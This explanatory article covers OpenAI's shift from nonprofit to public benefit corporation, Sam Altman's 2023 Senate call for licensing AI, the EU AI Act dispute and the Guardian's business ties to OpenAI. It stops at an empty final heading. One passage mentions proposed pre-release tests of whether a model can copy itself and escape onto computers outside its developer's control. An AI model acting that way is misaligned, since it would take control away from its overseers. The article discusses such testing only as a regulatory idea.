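# The Guardian's coverage of Sam Altman and OpenAI's restructuring

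## OpenAI, Sam Altman and the Guardian's reporting on them

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT, and Sam Altman is its chief executive. Since 2023 Altman has publicly called on governments to regulate AI. Over the same years OpenAI changed its legal form from a company under a nonprofit that limited what investors could earn to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The Guardian, a British daily newspaper with a large American readership, has reported on both. The Observer has also reported on them. It was the Guardian's Sunday sister paper until Guardian Media Group sold it to Tortoise Media in April 2025 (Ponsford, 2026, *Guardian grows revenue to record £282m boosted by US operation*, Press Gazette).

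### From nonprofit laboratory to capped-profit company

Altman was running Y Combinator, a Californian firm that funds start-ups, when the plan for OpenAI took shape. In 2015 he wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was coming anyway, it seemed good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a nonprofit through which the technology would belong to the world, with start-up-style pay for the people who built it. He added that the project would "aggressively support all regulation". Opponents of OpenAI's later restructuring quoted the message in an open letter, *Not for Private Gain* (2025).

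Altman, Musk, the engineer Greg Brockman and several others founded OpenAI that year as a nonprofit research laboratory. Their stated goal was to advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The laboratory had no products and lived on gifts. OpenAI (2024), in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, counted $137m in cash donations, less than a third of it from Musk, along with computing credits and discounts from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. (The open letter puts the donations at $130.5m.)

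By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that the best systems would need ever more computing power. They estimated that building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would take about $10bn, which was more than donors would give. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It also reworded its mission, removing the phrase about financial return. The new mission was "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

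OpenAI created a new company, OpenAI LP, to address its money problem. In its announcement, "OpenAI LP," OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, and anything above the limit would belong to the original nonprofit, whose board controlled the business. All investors and employees signed an agreement that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, its published statement of principles, came first, even if that cost them their whole stake. The Charter included a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before OpenAI did.

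OpenAI also wrote rules for its board. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions, including those about payouts, where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Such conflicts were a real possibility, since the investor Reid Hoffman sat on the 2019 board while his charitable foundation was among the company's backers.

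The cap applied to each investor's return rather than to the company's total profits, and OpenAI negotiated it separately with each investor. For the first round, OpenAI set it at 100 times the investment. An investor who put in $10m could therefore receive at most $1bn, the example TechCrunch gave when OpenAI announced the change. If that investor's share of the profits had come to $1.5bn, the remaining $500m would have gone to the nonprofit.

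The cap of 100 times the original investment was so high that a backer who turned $10m into $500m would not have reached it. The first round raised more than $100m, so its investors could together collect more than $10bn before any excess from their stakes reached the nonprofit. OpenAI expected lower multiples for later investors. But in 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. At that rate, it would double in about four years. OpenAI had not acknowledged any such change when the post appeared, so the reported increase is less well supported than the figure of 100, which comes from the company.

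Microsoft invested $1bn in OpenAI in 2019, after the first round, and became its most important investor. According to *Not for Private Gain*, Microsoft's contract gave it no right to AGI technologies, which would stay with the nonprofit. The nonprofit's power over the business became front-page news in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman, who returned to the job within days.

### Public benefit corporations and the attorneys general

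The capped-profit company lasted until October 2025, when OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, took over the business and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. Directors of an ordinary company work chiefly for its shareholders. Delaware law, as quoted in *Why OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025), requires a PBC's directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit stated in its certificate of incorporation.

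Under the 2019 agreements, OpenAI's mission outranked profit. PBC law, taken by itself, has directors balance the mission with profit and other considerations. *Not for Private Gain*, signed by lawyers, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, pointed out that a PBC's shareholders can sue over how directors strike that balance, while the public cannot. Shareholders have an obvious reason to push for returns. The objection is a serious one as a description of the law's default, but it was aimed at OpenAI's December 2024 proposal, and a company can accept stricter duties than the default.

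OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it wanted the form because investors would provide money on the scale it now needed only in exchange for "conventional equity", meaning ordinary shares without a special cap or an unfamiliar structure. It also complained that the 2019 arrangement did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission. Critics would say the arrangement was meant to keep the board from doing so.

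OpenAI could not make the change on its own authority, because a charity's directors cannot dispose of its assets as they like. A charity has no shareholders to sue careless directors, and its beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity, generally cannot sue either. American states give that task to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who supervises charities and their assets. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, had authority over OpenAI because the nonprofit is incorporated there and Delaware law sets its directors' duties. Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, had authority because OpenAI has its headquarters and holds charitable assets there.

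Those assets were unusual for a charity. OpenAI's nonprofit controlled one of the world's leading AI companies and had a claim on all profit above the caps. An attorney general therefore had to ask what those rights were worth and whether giving any of them up would serve the charity's purpose. *Not for Private Gain* argued that no sum of money would serve that purpose better than control did.

Frazier, a law scholar, likens the nonprofit's position to a contract. OpenAI received tax exemption and other benefits of charitable status, and in return it bound itself to its mission. Courts in Delaware and California can also look beyond an organisation's founding documents when they decide whether it has kept to them. Brockman's remark on a 2019 podcast that the goal "isn't to be the ones to build it" could therefore have legal significance, as could Altman's public statements. This makes accurate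 newspaper quotations more important for OpenAI than for most companies.

### Kinds of Guardian article

Staff reporters write much of the Guardian's news about OpenAI under their own names. Their reports are good evidence for what someone said at a hearing or on a stage, how a company answered a question, and when something happened. They are less dependable on corporate structure, because a short news story has little room to explain the difference between owning shares in a company and having the power to appoint its directors. Much of the dispute over OpenAI is about that difference.

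Other reports carry the credit "Guardian staff and agencies". Editors compile these partly or largely from wire services such as Reuters, the Associated Press and Agence France-Presse, which sell the same text to newspapers around the world. These reports are usually accurate on dates, sums and official statements, but they may not independently confirm what other papers print. If the Guardian and a Sydney paper give the same valuation for OpenAI, they may both have taken it from one wire story. That story may rest on one unnamed person, whose account readers can't check as they could a court filing.

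The Guardian also commissions essays from outsiders, including academics, campaigners and people who have worked in the industry. An essay is the best evidence of what its writer thinks, and often the clearest statement of an argument that news reports reduce to a line. The paper states its own position in its unsigned editorials, not in these essays, and their factual claims need the same checking as anyone else's. A writer who calls the restructuring a theft from the public is making an argument about charity law, and the Guardian's reputation has no bearing on whether that argument is good.

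Editors usually write the headlines, so a headline that goes further than the article is weak evidence of what the reporter found. The Guardian corrects articles on its website after publication, normally with a dated note at the end, but copies on other sites may lack the correction.

### The Guardian's dealings with OpenAI

The Guardian has a business relationship with OpenAI, which it also reports on, but at first it refused the company access to its site. In 2023 the paper said it was blocking GPTBot, the program OpenAI uses to collect web pages for training its models. A website does this by listing the crawler in a public file of instructions, and the block works only if the crawler's operator follows them. When a writer asked ChatGPT for the Guardian's headlines for the Reuters Institute's *How ChatGPT’s responses change*, the chatbot replied that access restrictions on the site prevented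 it from fetching them.

On 14 February 2025, Guardian Media Group and OpenAI announced a partnership. ChatGPT would draw on the Guardian's journalism, with attribution and links, and the Guardian would adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for businesses, to develop tools for its readers and its own operations. OpenAI (2025), in *OpenAI and Guardian Media Group launch content partnership*, promised "extended summaries" of articles, while the Guardian's statement, which Press Gazette printed, referred to "attributed short summaries and article extracts" from both new reporting and the archive. OpenAI's announcement mentions neither the Guardian's coverage of OpenAI nor training models on the articles.

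The Guardian and OpenAI did not publish the price of their deal. Press Gazette reported in February that the Guardian would receive compensation for the use of its journalism. In a more cautious Press Gazette report in June, *Former Guardian blogger alarmed that work included in OpenAI deal*, Waugh (2025) wrote that the Guardian was partly trading journalism for technology and had not disclosed whether it also received cash. A Guardian spokesperson told Waugh that such deals "form part of the revenue mix that supports our journalism", which suggests a cash payment but gives no sum.

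Whatever the OpenAI licence is worth, the Guardian has other sources of income. Ponsford reports that its revenue in the year to March 2026 was £282m, including £126m from paying online readers. A £1.35bn endowment covers its losses, which were £25m in the year to March 2025. These figures make it harder to argue that OpenAI has financial power over the paper. They don't show whether the deal has influenced any particular article, and neither the published terms nor Press Gazette's reports offer evidence that it has. The timing still matters to readers, because the Guardian reported on Altman's 2023 appeals for regulation before the partnership and on the last eight months of the restructuring after it.

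The open complaints about the deal have come from contributors. Dean Burnett, a neuroscientist who wrote more than 300 articles for the Guardian, told Waugh that nobody had asked his permission to include them, and objected to an AI system training on his work. The Guardian replied that it treats AI licences like its other distribution agreements when it comes to paying journalists.

Keith Underwood, then the group's chief financial and operating officer, defended the policy in an interview in *Guardian financial chief* (Tobitt, 2025). He said such deals were worth doing if they respected the paper's intellectual property, reached new audiences and sent traffic back to its site. The Economist, by contrast, had signed no AI deals because it regards products like ChatGPT as competitors. The day before the OpenAI announcement, the Guardian and other publishers had also sued the Canadian AI company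 Cohere, accusing it of using their content without permission.

By the end of 2025, ChatGPT often used the Guardian as a source when answering questions about the news. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 news questions to four AI tools that October and November. The Guardian was a source for 58% of ChatGPT's responses, according to IPPR's report *Revealed*, compared with 4% for the Telegraph and none for the BBC, which blocks OpenAI's crawlers. The Guardian's partnership with OpenAI is a plausible reason for the gap, but the study cannot isolate its effect. IPPR also cautioned that the sources these tools cite "can change overnight".

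## Altman's 2023 call for licensing and his world tour

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing AI models, which would require developers to get official permission to build or release a model above a set level of capability. Johana Bhuiyan covered the hearing for the Guardian that day in *OpenAI CEO calls for laws to mitigate 'risks of increasingly powerful' AI*. The headline quotes Altman's opening statement. Most of the detail came later in the hearing, which lasted nearly three hours. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) is the full official transcript.

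### The proposal

Altman testified alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and longstanding critic of systems like ChatGPT. The mood was friendly. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

Altman gave the clearest version of his plan when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three rules they would make as "queen or king for a day". He first proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Senator Lindsey Graham, who compared AI to nuclear power stations, had already asked whether the agency should be able to put a company out of business, and Altman had agreed that it should.

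He also wanted safety standards with specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto computers outside its developer's control. Finally, he wanted independent audits, in which experts from outside both the company and the agency would check whether a model met the standards.

Altman spoke only of licences with Graham and Kennedy, but his written version was a little softer. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a crucial threshold. A government can refuse to license a model, whereas it learns only that the model exists when a developer registers it.

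Marcus supported an agency too, and wanted AI systems to undergo a safety review, like the one American regulators apply to new drugs, before any company offered them to 100 million people. Montgomery did not want a new agency. IBM argued that the law should regulate particular uses of AI, such as in elections or hiring, and leave the underlying technology alone.

### What the proposal left open

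Altman did not settle which models would need a licence. When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him for a definition, he said the easiest approach would be to set a threshold of compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a model. He preferred to require a licence for any model with certain capabilities. Asked which capabilities, he first offered to follow up with Ossoff's office, then suggested two: influencing a person's behaviour or beliefs, and helping to create new biological agents.

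A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but better algorithms get more capability from the same amount, so any compute threshold would have to keep changing, as Altman acknowledged. Capabilities are closer to what people fear, but nobody can fully test them until the model exists, which is a problem for a system meant to license development as well as release.

The example of persuasion is also hard to reconcile with Altman's other answers. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for the approach to AGI. Yet he had told Senator Josh Hawley that models' ability to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns, with an election due the next year. Taken literally, a persuasion threshold might have covered GPT-4, which OpenAI was then selling, but the plan as Altman explained it to Hirono would have required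 no licence for any OpenAI product on the market.

He also left open who would choose and pay the auditors and what score would count as a pass. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run the agency himself, and Altman replied, "I love my current job". Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, warned that the companies would "run circles around" any agency Congress created if it lacked money and scientific expertise.

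The senators and Marcus also raised regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it supervises. Hawley thought this usually happened, and suggested letting injured people sue AI companies instead. Marcus described a version in which rules look strict but mostly keep out small competitors. Altman had anticipated this objection. He said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and that start-ups, researchers and open-source projects (which publish their models for others to use) should have more room. This answers the charge that he wanted to shut out newcomers, but a start-up that grew good enough to cross the threshold would still need a licence from an agency whose standards OpenAI had helped to write.

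### An atomic energy agency for AI

Altman had already suggested to Durbin that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, offered a precedent. He admitted that the idea sounded naive, but argued that advanced AI depended on a limited supply of chips and that the United States had enough power over that supply to set standards other countries would have to work with.

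Six days later he developed the idea with co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). The note was about systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". It proposed an international authority that could inspect any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, require audits, test for compliance and restrict how widely the developer released a system. Tracking computing power and electricity use might make this enforceable. Companies could adopt some of the rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then make them law before an international body existed.

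The note also raised the possibility of slowing AI development. Governments might merge the leading projects into one, or the developers might agree to limit how fast capabilities grew each year. Altman and his co-authors rejected a halt, which they thought would need something like worldwide surveillance and might still fail.

Alex Hern reported on the note in the Guardian on 24 May, in *OpenAI leaders call for regulation to prevent AI destroying humanity*. Other newspapers picked up his report. The News International's *OpenAI leaders ask for regulation of "superintelligent" AI to protect humanity* credited the Guardian but said the note appeared on Wednesday, although OpenAI had dated it Monday 22 May. The headlines' references to destroying or protecting humanity fairly reflect the note's phrase "existential risk". In the note, however, OpenAI opposed strict rules for ChatGPT, though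 a reader who saw only the headlines could easily have assumed it wanted them. OpenAI described the risks of existing systems as comparable to those of other internet technologies, and argued that models below a "significant capability threshold" should not face licences or audits.

### The dispute with the European Union

In May 2023 the EU was drafting its AI Act, which sorts systems by risk and puts extra duties on those it classes as high risk. The draft might have put ChatGPT and GPT-4, which were already on sale, in that class. Altman was then on a tour that the news agency AFP described as running "from Lagos to London". In a single week he met leading politicians in France, Spain, Poland, Germany and the UK, according to *OpenAI CEO's threat to quit EU draws lawmaker backlash*, a Reuters story in The Star.

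On Wednesday 24 May, Altman spoke at University College London. Billy Perrigo of Time magazine was there and quoted the remark with its conditions in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023): "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating". Altman added that there were "technical limits to what's possible". He called the law "not inherently flawed" and said he would like something between the European and American approaches. He was blunter with Reuters, calling the current draft over-regulation and saying he had heard it would "get pulled back".

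Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for industry, replied on Thursday 25 May. "There is no point in attempting blackmail," he tweeted, according to an AFP report in Malay Mail (2023). Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian member of the European Parliament who was leading work on the text, told Reuters that he did not expect it to be diluted "anytime soon" and invited Altman to put his concerns to Parliament. Altman had cancelled a visit to Brussels, according to two unnamed people in the same Reuters story.

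On Friday 26 May Altman tweeted that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave. DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) called this a U-turn, while Courthouse News wrote that he was trying to "calm the waters". Courthouse News's description seems more accurate, because Altman had never announced a plan to leave, and a company has to stop selling a product in places where it can't lawfully sell it. But he made his earlier remark about leaving while legislators were still writing the law, and he also predicted that they would weaken it, so Breton had good reason to hear the remark as pressure.

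The quarrel cooled quickly. By 30 May EU officials were telling Reuters that Breton would meet Altman in San Francisco in June, as *EU's Breton to discuss AI rules with OpenAI CEO in June* recounts. Breton hoped OpenAI would join a voluntary pact to apply the rules before they became enforceable. The Guardian published its own interview with Altman from the tour on 7 June, under the headline *What should the limits be?*

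Two weeks later, *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) showed that OpenAI's objections were not new. It reported, from documents that Time had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests, that the company had argued against treating general-purpose systems as high risk. OpenAI had told officials in 2022 that GPT-3, an earlier model, was "not a high-risk system" by itself, though people could put it to high-risk uses. Three of its employees had also met Commission officials in Brussels. One Commission source told Time that OpenAI feared overregulation and "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". International Business Times repeated the comment, but it is weaker evidence than the documents because the source was anonymous.

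OpenAI replied that it had commented on the draft at the request of EU policymakers and supported the aim of safe AI. The text Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high risk and gave the makers of large models a separate set of duties. OpenAI got much of what it had asked for. It is hard to tell how much its lobbying contributed, since Microsoft and Google had made similar arguments.

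### Gary Marcus's essay

At the end of the 2023 hearing, Marcus vouched for Altman, telling the senators that Altman's "sincerity in talking about those fears is very apparent physically" to someone in the next seat. Marcus later changed his mind. In an Observer essay, *OpenAI's Sam Altman is becoming one of the most powerful people on Earth. We should be very afraid* (3 August 2024), he argued that the public was being asked to trust one man with a hugely consequential technology, and that Altman had not been candid enough to justify that trust. Marcus's main examples included Altman's account of his finances and OpenAI's lobbying.

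The first example comes from the hearing, where Kennedy remarked that Altman must make a lot of money. "No. I'm paid enough for health insurance," Altman replied. "I have no equity in OpenAI." When Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent, he said, "I'm doing this because I love it." Marcus objected that Altman had a stake in Y Combinator, the start-up firm he used to run, and that Y Combinator had a stake in OpenAI. Marcus estimated that an indirect share of 0.1% of OpenAI would be worth nearly $100m.

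The transcript supports part of this. Altman's statement was accurate about shares he held directly, and OpenAI did not hide the rest. Its website disclosed that he had an indirect interest through a Y Combinator fund, and described that fund's investment as small. The 0.1% was Marcus's guess. But Kennedy had asked about money in general, and it was Altman who brought up equity. A fuller answer would have taken one more sentence, and Kennedy plainly came away thinking that Altman had no financial stake. It is fair to call the answer incomplete. To call it a lie would go further than the evidence does. (Whether Altman should own part of the company came up again during the restructuring.)

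Marcus contrasted Altman's public support for regulation with OpenAI's private lobbying to weaken it. Perrigo's documents confirm that OpenAI sought lighter duties under the EU law, but they date from 2022, well before the Senate hearing, so they do not show that Altman made senators a promise and then worked against it in Brussels. He also did not tell the senators that he wanted strict rules for existing models. Several of them raised the EU's work during the hearing, but none asked what OpenAI thought of it, and Altman did not volunteer its view.

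Marcus could have found a better test in California. In 2024 the state's legislators were considering SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the most expensive future models write safety plans and submit to outside audits. Altman had wanted to license roughly the same models and had proposed audits himself. OpenAI came out against the bill in August, after Marcus's essay appeared. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's sponsor that the federal government should make such rules because differing state laws would slow the industry down. Preferring national rules is respectable and fits Altman's 2023 proposal, but Congress had passed no such rules, so in practice OpenAI was arguing for waiting. The governor vetoed the bill in September.

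### Altman's position after 2023

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 to testify before the Commerce Committee. Fortune (2025) compared his appearance with his earlier call for an agency to license and audit AI models. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, asked what would happen to America's position in the AI race if it adopted a European-style system of prior government approval. Altman said that would be "disastrous". He accepted that there should be some rules but wanted a light federal framework that would not slow companies down.

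Cruz's wording invited that answer, and, as Fortune pointed out, the whole hearing was about competition with China. Even so, Altman's positions at the two hearings differed, because a licence is prior government approval and he had told Graham in 2023 that OpenAI had "been calling for this".

OpenAI published a proposed federal framework in June 2026. On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Their proposal is closer to the yearly limit on capability growth they floated in May 2023 than to the licence Altman described to the Senate.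 It starts with an agreement among companies, whereas the licence would have given a government agency the power to refuse permission.

One explanation is that Altman changed his mind about how to regulate AI but continued to worry about very powerful systems. Some evidence supports this. He had already told the Senate in 2023 that regulation might slow American companies enough for "China or somebody else" to overtake them, so his 2025 argument was an old concern that had grown in importance. The 2023 note and the 2026 proposal also share a central idea, and both would restrain OpenAI as well as its rivals. If Altman cared only about OpenAI's freedom to act, he had little reason to propose limits again after Washington had stopped asking for them.

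The other explanation is that Altman's support for regulation depended on how much it would burden OpenAI. In 2023 he favoured licences for models that did not yet exist. OpenAI objected when the EU proposed duties for models on sale, and again when California proposed duties for the next generation. By 2025 Altman was arguing against the kind of approval he had once requested. Limits agreed among the leading laboratories could also suit OpenAI, which is already one of them. At the first hearing, Blumenthal had described this pattern in industries that tell Congress "we're all in favor of rules, but not those rules", though he added that he sensed something more genuine in the witnesses before him.

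Self-interest better explains how OpenAI responded to particular laws, while a change of mind better explains why Altman has repeatedly returned to the idea of limiting the most powerful systems. Both could be true, since a person can sincerely fear a future technology and still resist rules that would cost his company money now. Altman's motives would be easier to judge if OpenAI backed a binding law that its own next model might not meet.

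## How OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation

In 2024 OpenAI began trying to change the rules it had set for itself in 2019. The Guardian covered the attempt in four reports between September 2024 and October 2025. During that time OpenAI changed its position on who would appoint the directors of the business, but kept its plan to give investors ordinary shares.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

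The Guardian first reported on the restructuring on 27 September 2024, before OpenAI had announced anything. Milmo's *OpenAI will restructure as for-profit company* relayed a Reuters story that the business would become a benefit corporation no longer controlled by the nonprofit's board. The nonprofit and Altman would each hold a stake. OpenAI was seeking $6.5bn from investors, and its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and two other senior people had just left. Altman denied that the departures were connected to the restructuring. A spokesperson said the nonprofit was "core to our mission and will continue to exist".

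That reply didn't address control, since a nonprofit can continue to exist without appointing anyone to a business's board. OpenAI declined to elaborate, so it gave no official figure for the nonprofit's stake and no comment on the profit cap.

OpenAI confirmed the plan on 27 December 2024, and the Guardian reported that a public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would hire its own leaders and staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would also exchange its interest in the existing company for shares in the new one, at a value set by independent financial advisers. OpenAI did not say what percentage of the new company the nonprofit would own.

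OpenAI also did not say in the announcement who would appoint the directors. Shareholders elect them in an ordinary corporation, so the nonprofit would presumably have voted its shares like any other large investor. OpenAI mentioned the cap only when describing the 2019 structure. It did not say it would remove the cap, but it promised "ordinary shares of stock", which have no such cap. It complained that the 2019 structure did not let the nonprofit "easily do more than control the for-profit", although control had been the nonprofit's main job since 2019.

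Reuters' *OpenAI outlines new for-profit structure in bid to stay ahead* (2024) described the plan as a way to raise more capital and remove the nonprofit parent's restrictions. Not For Private Gain, the campaign behind the open letter of that name, later wrote that OpenAI had not committed to making its charitable mission the PBC's stated purpose. This slightly overstates the case, because the December announcement named the mission as the PBC's public benefit, although a blog post is not a binding corporate document.

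### The funding that depended on the change

OpenAI wanted the new structure because it needed money that investors had made conditional on the change. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, and its partners had lined up as much as $40bn tied to the conversion, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Becomes a For-Profit Company*. SoftBank would release the final $22.5bn of that only if OpenAI completed the restructuring, SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reported. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, an analysis in the newsletter Obsolete, put the amount OpenAI might otherwise have had to repay investors at $26.6bn.

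It is less clear that OpenAI had no other way to raise the money. In a letter that Obsolete obtained, the company told California's attorney general that "many potential investors" had stayed out of recent rounds because of the nonprofit's role. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, replied that a cap of 100 times the investment "does not really constrain its ability to raise funds". His argument is persuasive for the first investors, but later ones had lower caps, which are easier to reach. By 2025 OpenAI did need to restructure to collect the money, partly because it had chosen to sign deals with conditions such as SoftBank's.

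### The reversal of May 2025

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Guardian's headline said that the company "reverses course", and the Associated Press described the decision similarly. In a letter to employees published by OpenAI (2025), Altman said that the decision followed talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit's board would continue to choose the business's directors, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI nonprofit keeps control as Sam Altman backs off restructuring plan*. The nonprofit would also become "a big shareholder", though Altman still gave no percentage.

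The rest of the December plan did not change. The business would still become a PBC, and investors would still get ordinary stock without a cap. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) judged that the announcement left Altman only partway towards his goal of separating the business from the nonprofit. That is true of control, but OpenAI got the financial terms it had asked for.

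Altman wrote that a capped-profit structure had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but made less sense "in a world of many great AGI companies". Competition does make it less likely that one company's investors will collect an enormous share of the world's wealth. But if profits on that scale are unlikely, the cap would rarely apply and investors would lose little by keeping it. Obsolete inferred from the effort to remove the cap that investors now saw a real chance of reaching it.

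Keeping the power to appoint directors also did not determine those directors' duties. In a follow-up letter, Not For Private Gain pointed out that under the May plan they would still have a PBC's default duties unless OpenAI wrote the mission's priority into the new company's certificate of incorporation.

### The structure completed in October 2025

The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025, and the Guardian's headline that day said OpenAI "completes conversion to for-profit". The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group PBC and can replace them at any time. Under conditions agreed with the states, the directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions.

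The two boards have nearly the same members. Every member of the Foundation's board, including Altman, also took a seat on the company's board, except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and attends the company's meetings without a vote. OpenAI promised that within a year a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board. Not For Private Gain (2026) found that OpenAI had not named that director by September 2026, though it had added two new directors to both boards. The Foundation has the legal power to dismiss the company's directors, but most of the people its board could dismiss are its own members.

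The Foundation received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. Current and former employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%. The company was then worth about $500bn, so the stakes come to:

- Foundation: 0.26 × $500bn = $130bn
- Microsoft: 0.27 × $500bn = $135bn
- everyone else: 0.47 × $500bn = $235bn

The restructuring removed the profit cap, so the nonprofit lost its claim to all profits above it. In partial compensation, the Foundation got a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. It gets these shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it gets more of them the further the price is above that mark. OpenAI did not publish how many shares the warrant covers. Obsolete cites a report in The Information that the warrant could bring "hundreds of billions of dollars" if the company reached a value of $5tn.

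Whether the charity made a good trade depends on how well OpenAI does. If OpenAI is very successful but falls short of AGI, the Foundation is probably better off, because it owns a quarter of the business now instead of waiting for profits above a cap that investors might never reach. If OpenAI builds AGI and captures a large part of the gains, the Foundation has given up a great deal of money. Obsolete describes a scenario, based on estimates by the economist Anton Korinek, in which OpenAI is worth $30.9tn. Under the old caps, Microsoft would have received less than 1% of that, or under $309bn, and most of the rest would have gone to the nonprofit. Under the new structure, Microsoft's 27% stake would be worth about $8.3tn, and the Foundation's 26% about $8tn before the warrant and any dilution. The scenario is highly speculative, but OpenAI created the caps for this kind of outcome.

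The Foundation also pledged $25bn to philanthropy, about 19% of what its shares were then worth. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), by OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, divided the pledge between health research and "AI resilience", meaning technical work to reduce the risks of AI. It set no deadline for spending the money.

### Microsoft's terms and the AGI panel

The restructuring needed Microsoft's consent, and Microsoft negotiated new terms in return. Until then, OpenAI alone could decide when it had built AGI, and declaring that it had could have ended or changed Microsoft's rights. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI might make the declaration too early. Under the October agreement, a panel of independent experts would have to verify any such declaration.

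Under the terms in OpenAI (2025), Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel confirmed AGI. It would have access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last until 2032 whatever the panel decided, and would cover models built after AGI. This was a large concession, because the earlier contract had kept AGI for the nonprofit. OpenAI also committed to buy another $250bn of Microsoft's cloud services. In exchange, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power.

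The panel soon lost its role in OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that these payments would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total limit. Microsoft kept its licence to 2032 but lost exclusivity. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) read the change as the end of the AGI clause, and noted that the two companies had called the process for determining AGI "unchanged" only two months earlier. The Decoder also reported that the clause was gone. OpenAI's announcement does not mention the panel, so it may still formally exist. The Guardian's October 2025 report predates the change and therefore now overstates the panel's importance.

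### The Foundation's $167bn and its Class N shares

At the end of 2025 the Foundation's holdings were worth about $167bn, making it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. It held $140.2bn in equity and $26.8bn in rights to further shares. The New York Times took the total from a tax filing, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the Times report.

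Most of the increase from $130bn to $167bn in two months comes from counting the rights, which the earlier figure left out. The equity rose by about $10bn, or 8%, to $140.2bn. If the Foundation still owned 26%, that implies a company worth about $539bn. The $26.8bn for the rights is presumably an estimate of what the warrant is worth, in which case it depends on assumptions about OpenAI's share price in 2040.

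Hardly any of this is cash. The Foundation began 2025 with about $14m on hand and gave about $41m to more than 200 organisations during the year. To spend $25bn it will probably have to sell shares or borrow against them, since OpenAI is losing money and is unlikely to pay dividends. Selling shares would ordinarily weaken an owner's control, but OpenAI gave the Foundation special Class N shares that keep its control separate from the size of its stake.

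In addition to its 26% equity stake, the Foundation holds the Class N shares, which carry the power to choose the board. Orson Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that it could sell its entire stake and still appoint the directors. They belong to a coalition critical of OpenAI and present this as a danger for future investors, whose company would be run by a charity that might have no money in it. For the Foundation, it looks more like an advantage, since it could sell shares to pay for its grants without giving up its say over AI.

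Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Class N shares also mean that the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell the business or issue more Class N shares. The same applies to issuing stock that carries a vote on directors, with an exception for some Class B shares. The memorandum calls the Foundation's power to appoint directors "sole" but not its power to remove them, so other shareholders may also be able to remove a director. It also lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the Class N shares, and most of that board's members also sit on the company's board.

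### The delayed listing and Altman's equity

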